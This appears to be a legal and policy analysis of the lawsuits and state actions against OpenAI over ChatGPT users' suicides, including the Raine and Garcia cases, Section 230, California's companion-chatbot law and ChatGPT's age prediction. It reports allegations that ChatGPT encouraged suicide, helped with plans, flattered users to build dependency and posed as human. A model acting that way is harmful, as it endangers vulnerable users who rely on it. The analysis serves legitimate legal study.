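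Many people have suicidal thoughts for years and do not die by suicide, so Adam's history of them does not show that his death was inevitable. California law also holds defendants responsible for harm to unusually vulnerable people, even if a healthier person would have escaped it. The jury would have to consider what changed after Adam began using ChatGPT. He had lived with suicidal thoughts for about five years, and he died seven months after he started using it regularly. ChatGPT may have made him worse, or his worsening condition may have led him to use it more. Both could have happened, which would be enough to prove causation if ChatGPT's part was substantial.

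The details of the last chats could matter more than the overall pattern. If ChatGPT answered a practical question and Adam then acted on the answer, a jury could directly connect that answer to his death without deciding what had caused his despair. OpenAI might argue that he could have found the same information elsewhere.

Even a large number of suicides among ChatGPT users cannot settle an individual case. Raine and Raine quote Altman's estimate, in a September 2025 interview, that "about 1,500 people a week" who had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT still died, and they treat this as an acknowledgement of an epidemic. The estimate does suggest that OpenAI should expect many suicidal users. But with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, some would die by suicide even if it had no effect, and the estimate does not separate the people ChatGPT harmed from those it helped or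 did not affect.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The closest decided case comes from Florida. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked with characters on the company's service, Character.AI. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge, Anne Conway, dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case continue. Bloomberg Law's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025) reports that the surviving claims included wrongful death.

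Conway accepted that the Character.AI app could be a product. She allowed claims over defects in the app itself, but not over the "ideas or expressions" users encountered there, according to *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under this distinction, a missing age check counts as a defect. The alleged encouragement of suicide is harder to classify, because a model's tendency to agree with its users may come from its design, but users encounter it only in words.

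The company had also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway let it rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In a passage quoted by Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left room for them to try again, and The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) described the free-speech argument as rejected "at least for now".

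At that early stage, Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. She also did not rule on Section 230, which the company had not used as a ground for dismissal.

Tech Justice Law Project, whose director represented Garcia, stressed that Conway had kept the founders in the case because of their personal involvement with the product. The issue there was whether a Florida court had power over the founders. That point would hardly help the OpenAI plaintiffs, who are suing Altman in California, where he lives, though they may find the ruling encouraging. They still have to show what he personally did wrong.

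Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, said in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* that the ruling "sets a new precedent for legal accountability". Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it, because Conway is a trial judge and was applying Florida law to the product claims. California's state courts must follow their own higher courts on state law and the US Supreme Court on the First Amendment.

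No higher court reviewed the decision. According to National Law Review, Conway refused in July 2025 to allow an early appeal. The parties then settled, on 7 January 2026 according to swspeech.pages.dev, a site that follows cases about AI and speech. Judge Schulman can adopt Conway's reasoning in San Francisco, but he will have no verdict or appeal ruling from her case to guide him.

### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

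In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". The label matters because strict product liability covers products, while someone harmed by a service normally has to prove that its provider was careless.

The law on software is less settled than either side's confident claims suggest. Ayanian writes that courts have typically treated software as a service, but the California case he cites for this is a 1984 dispute over sales tax on programs delivered on punch cards. A court could treat software differently in a wrongful-death case than in a tax case.

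OpenAI has better support in the litigation over social media. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled on an early challenge by the companies. She dismissed the product liability claims but allowed the negligence claim to continue against every defendant, according to her later *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). Another California trial judge had similarly found, in a case against Meta, that Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product".

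Other judges have been more willing to treat software as a product. The federal judge handling similar social media cases in California examined each disputed feature separately instead of classifying the platforms as a whole. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California trial judge let a product liability claim over the Uber app continue because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product, an allegation she had to accept at that stage. She also refused to consider other trial courts' decisions, noting that such rulings have "no precedential value". Schulman is therefore also free to disagree with Kuhl.

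The families can argue that ChatGPT is closer to a product than social media is, because OpenAI makes one model, supplies it to millions of people, and has its own system write the replies. OpenAI can respond that users get a continuing exchange of words and ideas, which the company keeps changing. It can add that judges have long hesitated to treat the ideas in a book as a product. A court that looked at features one by one might split the case, treating the lack of an automatic cut-off as a product defect and a remark about the meaning of life as expression.

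If OpenAI won this argument, it would defeat the strict liability claims, but the families could still sue for negligence and unfair competition. The plaintiffs in Kuhl's court could also still sue for negligence.

### Section 230

Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists Section 230 among the defences in OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit. Lawyers usually include every defence they might want later, so its presence does not show how much OpenAI intends to rely on it.

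Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts something dangerous on a social network, anyone it injures generally cannot sue the network for carrying it. But the protection does not cover material the company created or helped create.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output (*OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). Nobody outside OpenAI wrote ChatGPT's messages to Adam. OpenAI could argue that the model learned from other people's writing and that users shape its replies with their questions. That argument would stretch the law a long way, since the model composes new sentences and OpenAI trains it to do so in a particular way.

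Social media companies have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection because their users write the posts, but even they have not always succeeded. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025), Kuhl wrote that a company could not be liable for deciding to allow certain content, but she let experts testify about the platforms' design. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that she later rejected the companies' Section 230 arguments again and sent three cases to trial.

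Kerschner and colleagues, writing for companies that may face such suits, expect the parties to argue over immunity first and then over ordinary product liability questions. They cite a federal judge in New York who dismissed addiction claims because the state's law required a physical injury. A death meets that requirement, so the wrongful-death suits avoid a problem that may weaken claims of psychological harm alone.

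### The First Amendment

Free speech is probably a more serious defence than Section 230, because it does not depend on someone else having written the words. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that the free speech defence was untested for generative AI. If a chatbot's replies qualify for protection, he said, the conversations with Adam might be protected too, "just like it's protected to publish a book about suicide".

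*McCollum*, the case about the Osbourne record, gives this argument some support in California. The appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the parents' claims because the music was neither directed at causing an imminent suicide nor likely to cause one. It also found that the defendants owed no duty of care to a listener who might react that way. Character Technologies' lawyer relied on the same line of cases in Florida. Unlike Conway's order, a published California appeals decision binds the state's trial judges unless they can distinguish it.

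The families have good grounds for distinguishing the Osbourne case. Osbourne recorded his song for a general audience, without knowing who would hear it or in what state of mind. ChatGPT wrote to one person who had said he wanted to die, answered his questions and adapted its replies to his plans. A human friend who did this could not necessarily escape liability by calling it speech. Jain similarly told the Daily Journal that machines should not get legal protections that people lack.

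In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which concerned a man who had gone online to encourage strangers to end their lives, Minnesota's supreme court decided that the state could punish assisting a suicide, even through words, but not merely encouraging or advising it. California courts need not follow that decision. If they drew the same distinction, the families would have a stronger case with allegations of practical help than with replies that romanticised death.

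OpenAI could also lose the argument earlier, as Character Technologies did, by failing to persuade a judge that a model's output is speech. Conway's doubt was partly about intent, since nobody chose the particular words. This creates a tension for the families, who would like a court to find too little human intention in ChatGPT's replies for them to be protected speech, but enough in OpenAI's design to show that the company deliberately encouraged suicide. The two positions are consistent if the wrongful act is the choice of design and the replies are only its result.

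### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI says Adam misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of use. In California, misuse is a complete defence to product liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the jury treats it as the sole cause. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that the company foresaw such use. Altman's estimate of how many suicidal people use ChatGPT makes it even harder for OpenAI to argue otherwise.

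Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. California juries can divide responsibility between a careless user and the maker of a defective product. If a jury found Adam 20 per cent at fault, his parents would receive 20 per cent less. The jury would have to compare his conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of his age, intelligence and experience, so a large reduction is less likely than it would be for an adult. Jurors may also be reluctant to blame a person of any age for being suicidal.

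The terms of use are a contract, and under California's Family Code a minor can cancel most contracts. If the minor dies, the heirs or the estate's representative can do so. The Raines could therefore resist enforcement of the terms as a contract, though OpenAI could still use the terms as evidence that it had told Adam what not to do. The families of adults cannot make this argument and would have to rely on the argument that the misuse was foreseeable.

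### The limit on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not use this defence for ChatGPT's responses.

The ban is narrow, and a company can still present evidence that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people were at fault. OpenAI could therefore tell a jury that it could not predict a particular reply, as long as it was disputing foreseeability and not claiming that the model alone was responsible. The two arguments may sound similar in practice.

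The first group of deaths happened before the law took effect, and California courts usually presume that a new law does not apply to earlier conduct. The families might reply that this law only limits what a defendant may argue at a trial that has not yet begun. The dispute may not matter much, since none of the defences that Particle.news lists depends on claiming that ChatGPT acted autonomously.

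### Missing age checks and safeguards added later

Raine and Raine raise the lack of age verification in their negligence claim, where they say a careful company would have included it, and in their unfair-competition claim. They do not name it among the specific design defects in their strict liability claim, which are conflicting instructions, the failure to end conversations about self-harm, and features meant to create dependency. Because they describe the defects as "including" those three, they could probably still argue that ChatGPT was defective without a way to identify minors.

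To win on this point, a family would have to show that OpenAI could have identified the user as a minor, that it could have given minors a safer version, and that the safer version would probably have prevented the death. The Raines' case is unusual because ChatGPT's memory had already recorded Adam's age. That makes it harder to blame his death on a missing age check, but it also supports a more damaging accusation, that OpenAI had the information and did not use it.

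OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026, so the families have an obvious reason to ask before a jury why it didn't do so earlier. Whether they may ask depends on the claim. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code bars using later precautions as evidence of negligence or other culpable conduct if taking them earlier would have made the event less likely. Lawmakers did not want companies to leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission of fault.

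The rule is different for strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a vehicle maker had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after an accident. California's supreme court let the plaintiff use the change as evidence that the earlier design was defective. It reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's fault. It also reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to keep selling a dangerous product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

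Under *Ault*, the Raines could use age prediction to argue that a safer design was possible, but it would not prove that GPT-4o was defective. OpenAI could say that a system ready in 2026 was not feasible in 2024, or that improving a product does not mean the earlier version was unsafe. Internal records of when OpenAI first considered estimating users' ages could be more persuasive than the feature's launch.

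If a trial included both strict liability and negligence claims, the judge could tell jurors to consider age prediction only for strict liability, though jurors may find that difficult. The judge could also exclude the evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice far outweighed its value. Section 1151 does not bar evidence of later precautions offered for other purposes, so if an OpenAI witness testified that age prediction had been impossible, the families could use the launch to challenge that testimony, even in the negligence claim.

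If Schulman decided that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the families would therefore lose their strict liability claims and, with them, their main way of showing the jury that OpenAI later added age prediction. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg already faces a stricter rule, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also bars the use of later precautions to prove a product defect. The rule would matter little in that case, since age prediction would not have protected an adult.

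Safeguards that OpenAI added later could help it oppose an injunction. A judge deciding whether to order changes must consider ChatGPT as it is now, and may see no need to ban a practice that has ended and is unlikely to return. But the Raines called the first measures OpenAI took after they sued "cosmetic", and they want mandatory age verification, which age prediction does not provide.

Section 1151 would probably not affect evidence about the launch in the Habib case, because OpenAI had begun using age prediction before Mathias died.

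## What state attorneys general and state chatbot laws demand

A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can sue OpenAI on behalf of the public without representing anyone who has died. These suits usually rely on the state's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which resembles the FTC's. Under that ban, the state has to show that OpenAI misled or endangered users, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

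A state can also ask for penalties that a family cannot. In Florida's *Complaint* (2026), the attorney general, James Uthmeier, seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under the Florida law, willful violations include conduct that a company should have known was unfair or deceptive. Florida can ask for these penalties in its first case against a company, whereas the FTC usually has to wait until the company breaks an order. Uthmeier says tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, so both sides would have strong reason to dispute how violations are counted.

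An attorney general can ask for an order that protects every user in the state without first showing a financial loss, which a private plaintiff must show under California's Unfair Competition Law. The order would apply only in that state, but OpenAI might find it easier to change ChatGPT nationally than to run a separate version for one state, such as Florida.

States can also demand documents before they sue, and some attorneys general, unlike the FTC, can prosecute crimes. Florida's attorney general announced that state prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation after reading the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

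### The letters of August and December 2025

On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general from both parties wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about children's safety. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) says they were responding to internal documents showing that Meta had approved sexualised roleplay between its chatbots and children. Meta was the main target. The attorneys general admitted that regulators had been slow to deal with social media, and ended with the warning "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," which the Louisiana Attorney General quoted.

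On 9 December, state attorneys general (2025) wrote to the same companies with more specific demands. They were now worried about sycophantic replies and "delusional" ones, meaning replies that are false or misleading, including those in which a chatbot passes itself off as human. The harms they listed included the deaths of Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams, though they did not name them.

The letter asked for sixteen changes, including independent audits, permanent on-screen warnings and a separation between decisions about revenue and decisions about safety. Three of the requests bear directly on young users:

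- Companies should stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, drug use, violence or secrecy from parents on children's accounts.
- They should publish rules on when they will report worrying conversations to parents, mental health professionals or the police.
- They should tailor conversations to users' ages, so that young children do not see the same violent and sexual material as adults.

A company can do the first and third only if it has some idea which users are children, but the attorneys general did not say how it should find out. It could, for example, use age prediction or ask everyone for an identity document.

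The letter was not legally binding, but its signatories warned that companies without better safeguards might already be breaking state law. They asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction four days later, though the timing alone does not show a connection. Florida, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia signed the letter and later sued OpenAI.

### What California and Delaware had to bargain with

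The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a much stronger position than the rest because OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California, and both states supervise charities. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

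Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware had already used this position once. In May 2025, after talks with their offices, OpenAI dropped its original plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company then needed them to accept the revised plan, and delay could have been expensive. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, depended on OpenAI lifting its limit on investors' profits by early 2026.

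On 5 September, ten days after the Raines sued, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor. They had met the company's lawyers in Delaware earlier that week. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* quotes them on the recent deaths: "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work." They added that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this. The Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* reported that they wanted safety to improve before they approved the restructuring. Taylor replied that safety was OpenAI's "highest priority", according to SHOOTonline.

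Bonta's tone had softened by 23 September. In an interview reported in Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), he said he had spoken to Altman about the Raine suit and was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response. He thought the company was working urgently to change ChatGPT.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, required little of OpenAI on teenagers. OpenAI agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but the clause doesn't specify any measures or a deadline, and the agreement doesn't mention age checks. Because OpenAI promised only to "continue", it could argue that its existing safeguards were enough.

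The promises about control of the company were more exact. The nonprofit's safety committee kept the power to halt the release of a model, even one that met the company's own risk thresholds. Senior staff would be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, giving California a regular chance to ask about young users. The commitments Jennings published the next day also covered governance and safety in general, with no specific promise about teenagers.

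The two states may have won informal promises that are not in the documents. But once they agreed not to oppose the restructuring, they could no longer withhold approval to get further changes to ChatGPT. They could still sue. The California agreement does not affect either side's rights in other litigation, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026, though over a cybersecurity incident.

### California's companion-chatbot law

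Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 on 13 October 2025. Most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, less than three weeks before OpenAI began using age prediction.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. It defines such a chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

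ChatGPT probably falls under the law. Many people use it for work, but others confide in it, so it is hardly used "only" for productivity. Its memory of earlier chats also helps it sustain something like a relationship. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded from the bill's wording that it could cover even a business chatbot that people can also use socially. OpenAI could argue that lawmakers meant dedicated companion apps, but the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever its maker calls it.

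| User | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person | State clearly that it is artificial |
| Every user | Have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish its details |
| Every user | Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
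| A user the company knows is a minor | Disclose that the user is talking to AI |
| A user the company knows is a minor | By default, give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| A user the company knows is a minor | Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct |

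The law does not require companies to check users' ages. The duties for minors begin only when the company "knows" that a user is a minor, and the text does not specify whether a prediction counts as knowledge. Once OpenAI had moved an account into the teen experience, it would struggle to argue that it did not know the user was a minor, even though the system sometimes misclassifies adults. A competitor that did not estimate users' ages might have fewer duties, much as it would under COPPA.

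The rule on suicide is stricter in that it applies to users of every age. It would have covered adults such as Zane Shamblin if it had been in force when they used ChatGPT. A company may not run the chatbot without the required protocol, which must at least include a crisis referral. If a chatbot gave a hotline number and then helped with a suicide plan, a family could argue that the protocol had failed. The company might answer that the law requires it to maintain a protocol but does not make it liable for every failure.

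The law requires much less than the Raines want. It does not require companies to end conversations about suicide, alert parents or have a person review the chat.

Anyone injured because a company broke the law can sue, even if they lost no money or property. They can seek an injunction, lawyers' fees and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A bereaved family's actual damages would normally be far higher than $1,000, so the minimum matters more to users with small losses. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) warned companies of "potentially steep damages". Plaintiffs can still bring older claims such as negligence.

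From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The reports will include the number of crisis referrals and the company's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. Such figures have so far come out mainly through lawsuits and company statements. But the number of referrals, like OpenAI's count in the Raine case, will not show what else the chatbot wrote.

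Newsom vetoed a separate bill, AB 1064, that would have required safeguards for minors using companion chatbots. Less than a day later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults". Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office accused OpenAI of putting profit first in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). SB 300, a later bill to amend SB 243, was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

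Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), could change what OpenAI knows about its users. As signed, it applies from 1 January 2027. It requires makers of operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and to send app developers a signal of the user's age range. The law treats a developer that receives this signal as knowing that range. If the signal indicated that a ChatGPT user was under 18, OpenAI could therefore owe that user SB 243's protections for minors, even if its own system had predicted that the user was an adult. The law does not require proof of age, however, so the signal's accuracy depends on the age entered at setup.

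### Florida's suit of June 2026

On 1 June 2026, more than four months after ChatGPT's age prediction began rolling out, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The suit includes claims for consumer-protection violations, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. It covers mass shootings and unreliable answers as well as harm to children.

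The complaint alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", and that the paid version asks for an age without checking it. It never mentions age prediction. In a reply quoted by KEYT, OpenAI cited its "age prediction tool" and its policy of giving users the more protective version when it is not confident about their age.

Both sides can be partly right, because age prediction estimates a user's age without requiring proof. Uthmeier's lawyers accuse OpenAI of offering unsuitable content to children without "any" age verification and, separately, without "adequate" age verification. If a court decided that age prediction counted as verification, Florida could still argue that it was inadequate. The lawyers do not make that argument in detail in the complaint, and they give no figures on how often age prediction mistakes a child for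 an adult.

Some of Florida's evidence is also too old to test the system. The complaint cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for risky behaviour. A study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that chatbots, including ChatGPT, often endorsed harmful ideas from simulated teenagers. Both came out in August 2025, so they help explain why OpenAI might have needed better protections but cannot show whether the 2026 ones work.

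Florida also criticises the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Children do not have to link their accounts to a parent's, and even parents with linked accounts get alerts only in "limited situations".

Florida also argues that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without the parental consent COPPA requires, and that this is an unfair practice under state law. Florida infers that OpenAI has actual knowledge of these children partly from widespread reporting that they use ChatGPT. OpenAI can answer that knowing some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. Florida's stronger allegation is that some children under 13 told ChatGPT their age.

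Florida bases a fraud claim against OpenAI on the company's advertising, which stated that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". New protections for teenagers could reduce the risk of harm, but advertising them too confidently could give a state another reason to sue.

Besides penalties and damages, Florida wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental notice and consent. It also asks the court to ban the practices that the complaint calls unfair, which include operating without age verification, though its final list of requests does not name age verification. Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18, so it would not tell OpenAI which users an order about children under 13 covered.

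### The eight suits of October 2026

Condon (2026) reported on 13 June, in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, that several more states were investigating OpenAI and had subpoenaed it over users' safety. The company said it would respond constructively, and that it had built age prediction because it believed children should be treated as children.

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before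 the states sued OpenAI.

The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and keep talking. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused it of coaching people to commit suicide "while pretending to be their fake friend". The states also say OpenAI hid these risks from consumers.

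These complaints are mainly about how ChatGPT behaves during conversations, which age prediction can improve only for users it identifies as young. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports no specific criticism of age prediction. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections for users, civil penalties and damages. Some of their demands have little to do with children, such as limits on developing AI models that improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Campbell's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (2026) also connects the suits with the company's recent trouble with rogue AI agents.

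OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", citing parental controls, break reminders and models suited to a user's age. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards. The company conceded that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole AI industry.

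## How ChatGPT's age prediction works and which alleged failures it addresses

ChatGPT asks new users their age at sign-up and puts anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 directly into the teen experience, which OpenAI has called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. Age prediction is mainly meant to find teenagers who claim to be adults.

### From sign-up to the teen experience

The system is a machine-learning model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. In January 2026, OpenAI named four signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The January list was not exhaustive, so the model may have used topics from the start.

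Each of these signals is weak on its own. For example, questions about algebra at five in the afternoon could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher. The model has to combine many signals, and OpenAI said the rollout would help it learn which ones improve accuracy. OpenAI's descriptions don't give the weight of each signal or the score at which the model treats a user as a minor.

The estimate can override the age a user gave at sign-up. It can also change over time, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be moved to the teen experience. OpenAI then sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT inviting the user to verify their age. If OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, its stated policy is to "default to a safer experience".

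The teen experience runs on the same chatbot, with different settings, instructions and filters. At launch, OpenAI said it would reduce exposure to:

- graphic violence
- viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour
- role play involving sex, romance or violence
- depictions of self-harm
- material that shames people for their bodies or encourages harmful diets and extreme ideals of beauty

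The examples on the current help page leave out depictions of self-harm. OpenAI has probably kept that protection, because its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) still lists self-harm among the areas with extra safeguards. The August version also added study tools, break reminders and alerts to parents about eating disorders. Under its updated rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Accounts in the teen experience get no ads.

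The help page now has special instructions for Italy, so the later European Union rollout has evidently reached at least part of the bloc, but OpenAI gives no date.

### How an adult regains full access

An adult placed in the teen experience can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions or verify their age through Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both; in Italy it may ask for both. If the user uploads an ID, Persona checks the birth date and compares the photo with the selfie. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

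The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), a report on a trial funded by the Australian government, describes Persona's product as estimating age from facial features, with documents as an optional fallback. An adult who uses a selfie to correct ChatGPT's age prediction may therefore be replacing one estimate with another. People aged 18 or 19 are likely to have the most trouble, because their habits and faces resemble those of 17-year-olds.

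OpenAI promised in January that wrongly restricted adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But under its current instructions, adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the ordinary version of ChatGPT, while others have to check whether their account offers the option.

Parents have less power to correct the opposite mistake, when ChatGPT treats a teenager as an adult. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells parents that only the teenager can complete the age check. A teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so.

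### Missed minors and restricted adults

Age prediction can miss a minor or mistakenly restrict an adult. A model of this type usually gives each account a score, and the company chooses a cut-off above which it treats the user as a minor. Some adults use ChatGPT much as teenagers do, so the scores of the two groups overlap. Lowering the cut-off therefore catches more minors but also restricts more adults. OpenAI would need better signals or a better model to reduce both errors at once.

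Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the model misses 10 per cent of the minors and flags 5 per cent of the adults as minors. These error rates are not OpenAI's.

| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| All accounts | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

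The model wrongly flags only one adult in twenty, but because adults outnumber minors nine to one, one in three flagged accounts belongs to an adult.

If the company lowered the cut-off so that the model missed 5 per cent of minors but flagged 10 per cent of adults, it would catch 5,000 more minors and restrict 45,000 more adults. Nearly half of the flagged accounts would then belong to adults.

Minors who give their real age at sign-up also affect the result, because they enter the teen experience without prediction. If half of the minors in the original example did so, the model would have to find the other 50,000 among 950,000 accounts. At the original error rates, it would catch 45,000 minors and restrict 45,000 adults, so half of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

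Most adults mistaken for minors lose some content and features until they pass a check. A minor mistaken for an adult gets none of the teen protections and may see advertising, and the family may never find out. That difference supports OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer setting when in doubt, but adults object to being restricted. On launch day, Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) warned that a similar system at YouTube had wrongly flagged "countless" adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* later reported the same complaint about ChatGPT.

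### Reported error rates and tests

OpenAI's age prediction system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gave the same figure and put the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week. At that rate, the system would mistake about 12 million minors for adults if it had to classify all of them. The real number may be lower, since some give their true age at sign-up. OpenAI told the Journal that its model performed to industry standards and that no such system would be completely foolproof.

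The 12 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how many adults the model wrongly flagged at the same setting, because a model that flagged every account would miss no minors. The figure also comes from an earlier version of the system, which OpenAI says it keeps refining.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tried to trigger age prediction in September 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* describes how researchers wrote as young teenagers from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 different prompts over seven days, in more than 160 new chats, during and outside school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into the teen experience.

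The test can't produce an error rate because it used only a few accounts, run by adults posing as minors. A model that relies on long-term habits might also have identified the accounts as minors' later. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, written for Common Sense Media's research institute, responds that a week is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version. The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy for uncertain cases, since there should be some doubt about a user who gives their age as 19 at sign-up and 13 in conversation.

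Independent trials have measured age estimation from faces much more thoroughly. The Australian trial tested systems on school students and on "mystery shoppers", people who tried them as ordinary customers would. Thirteen vendors took part, and the report gives two totals for facial image tests, 27,457 and 28,514. The best systems were off by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but these averages don't show the large errors near an age limit. The table shows how well seven providers judged whether someone was at least 13.

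| True age | Tests | Judged to be 13 or over | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
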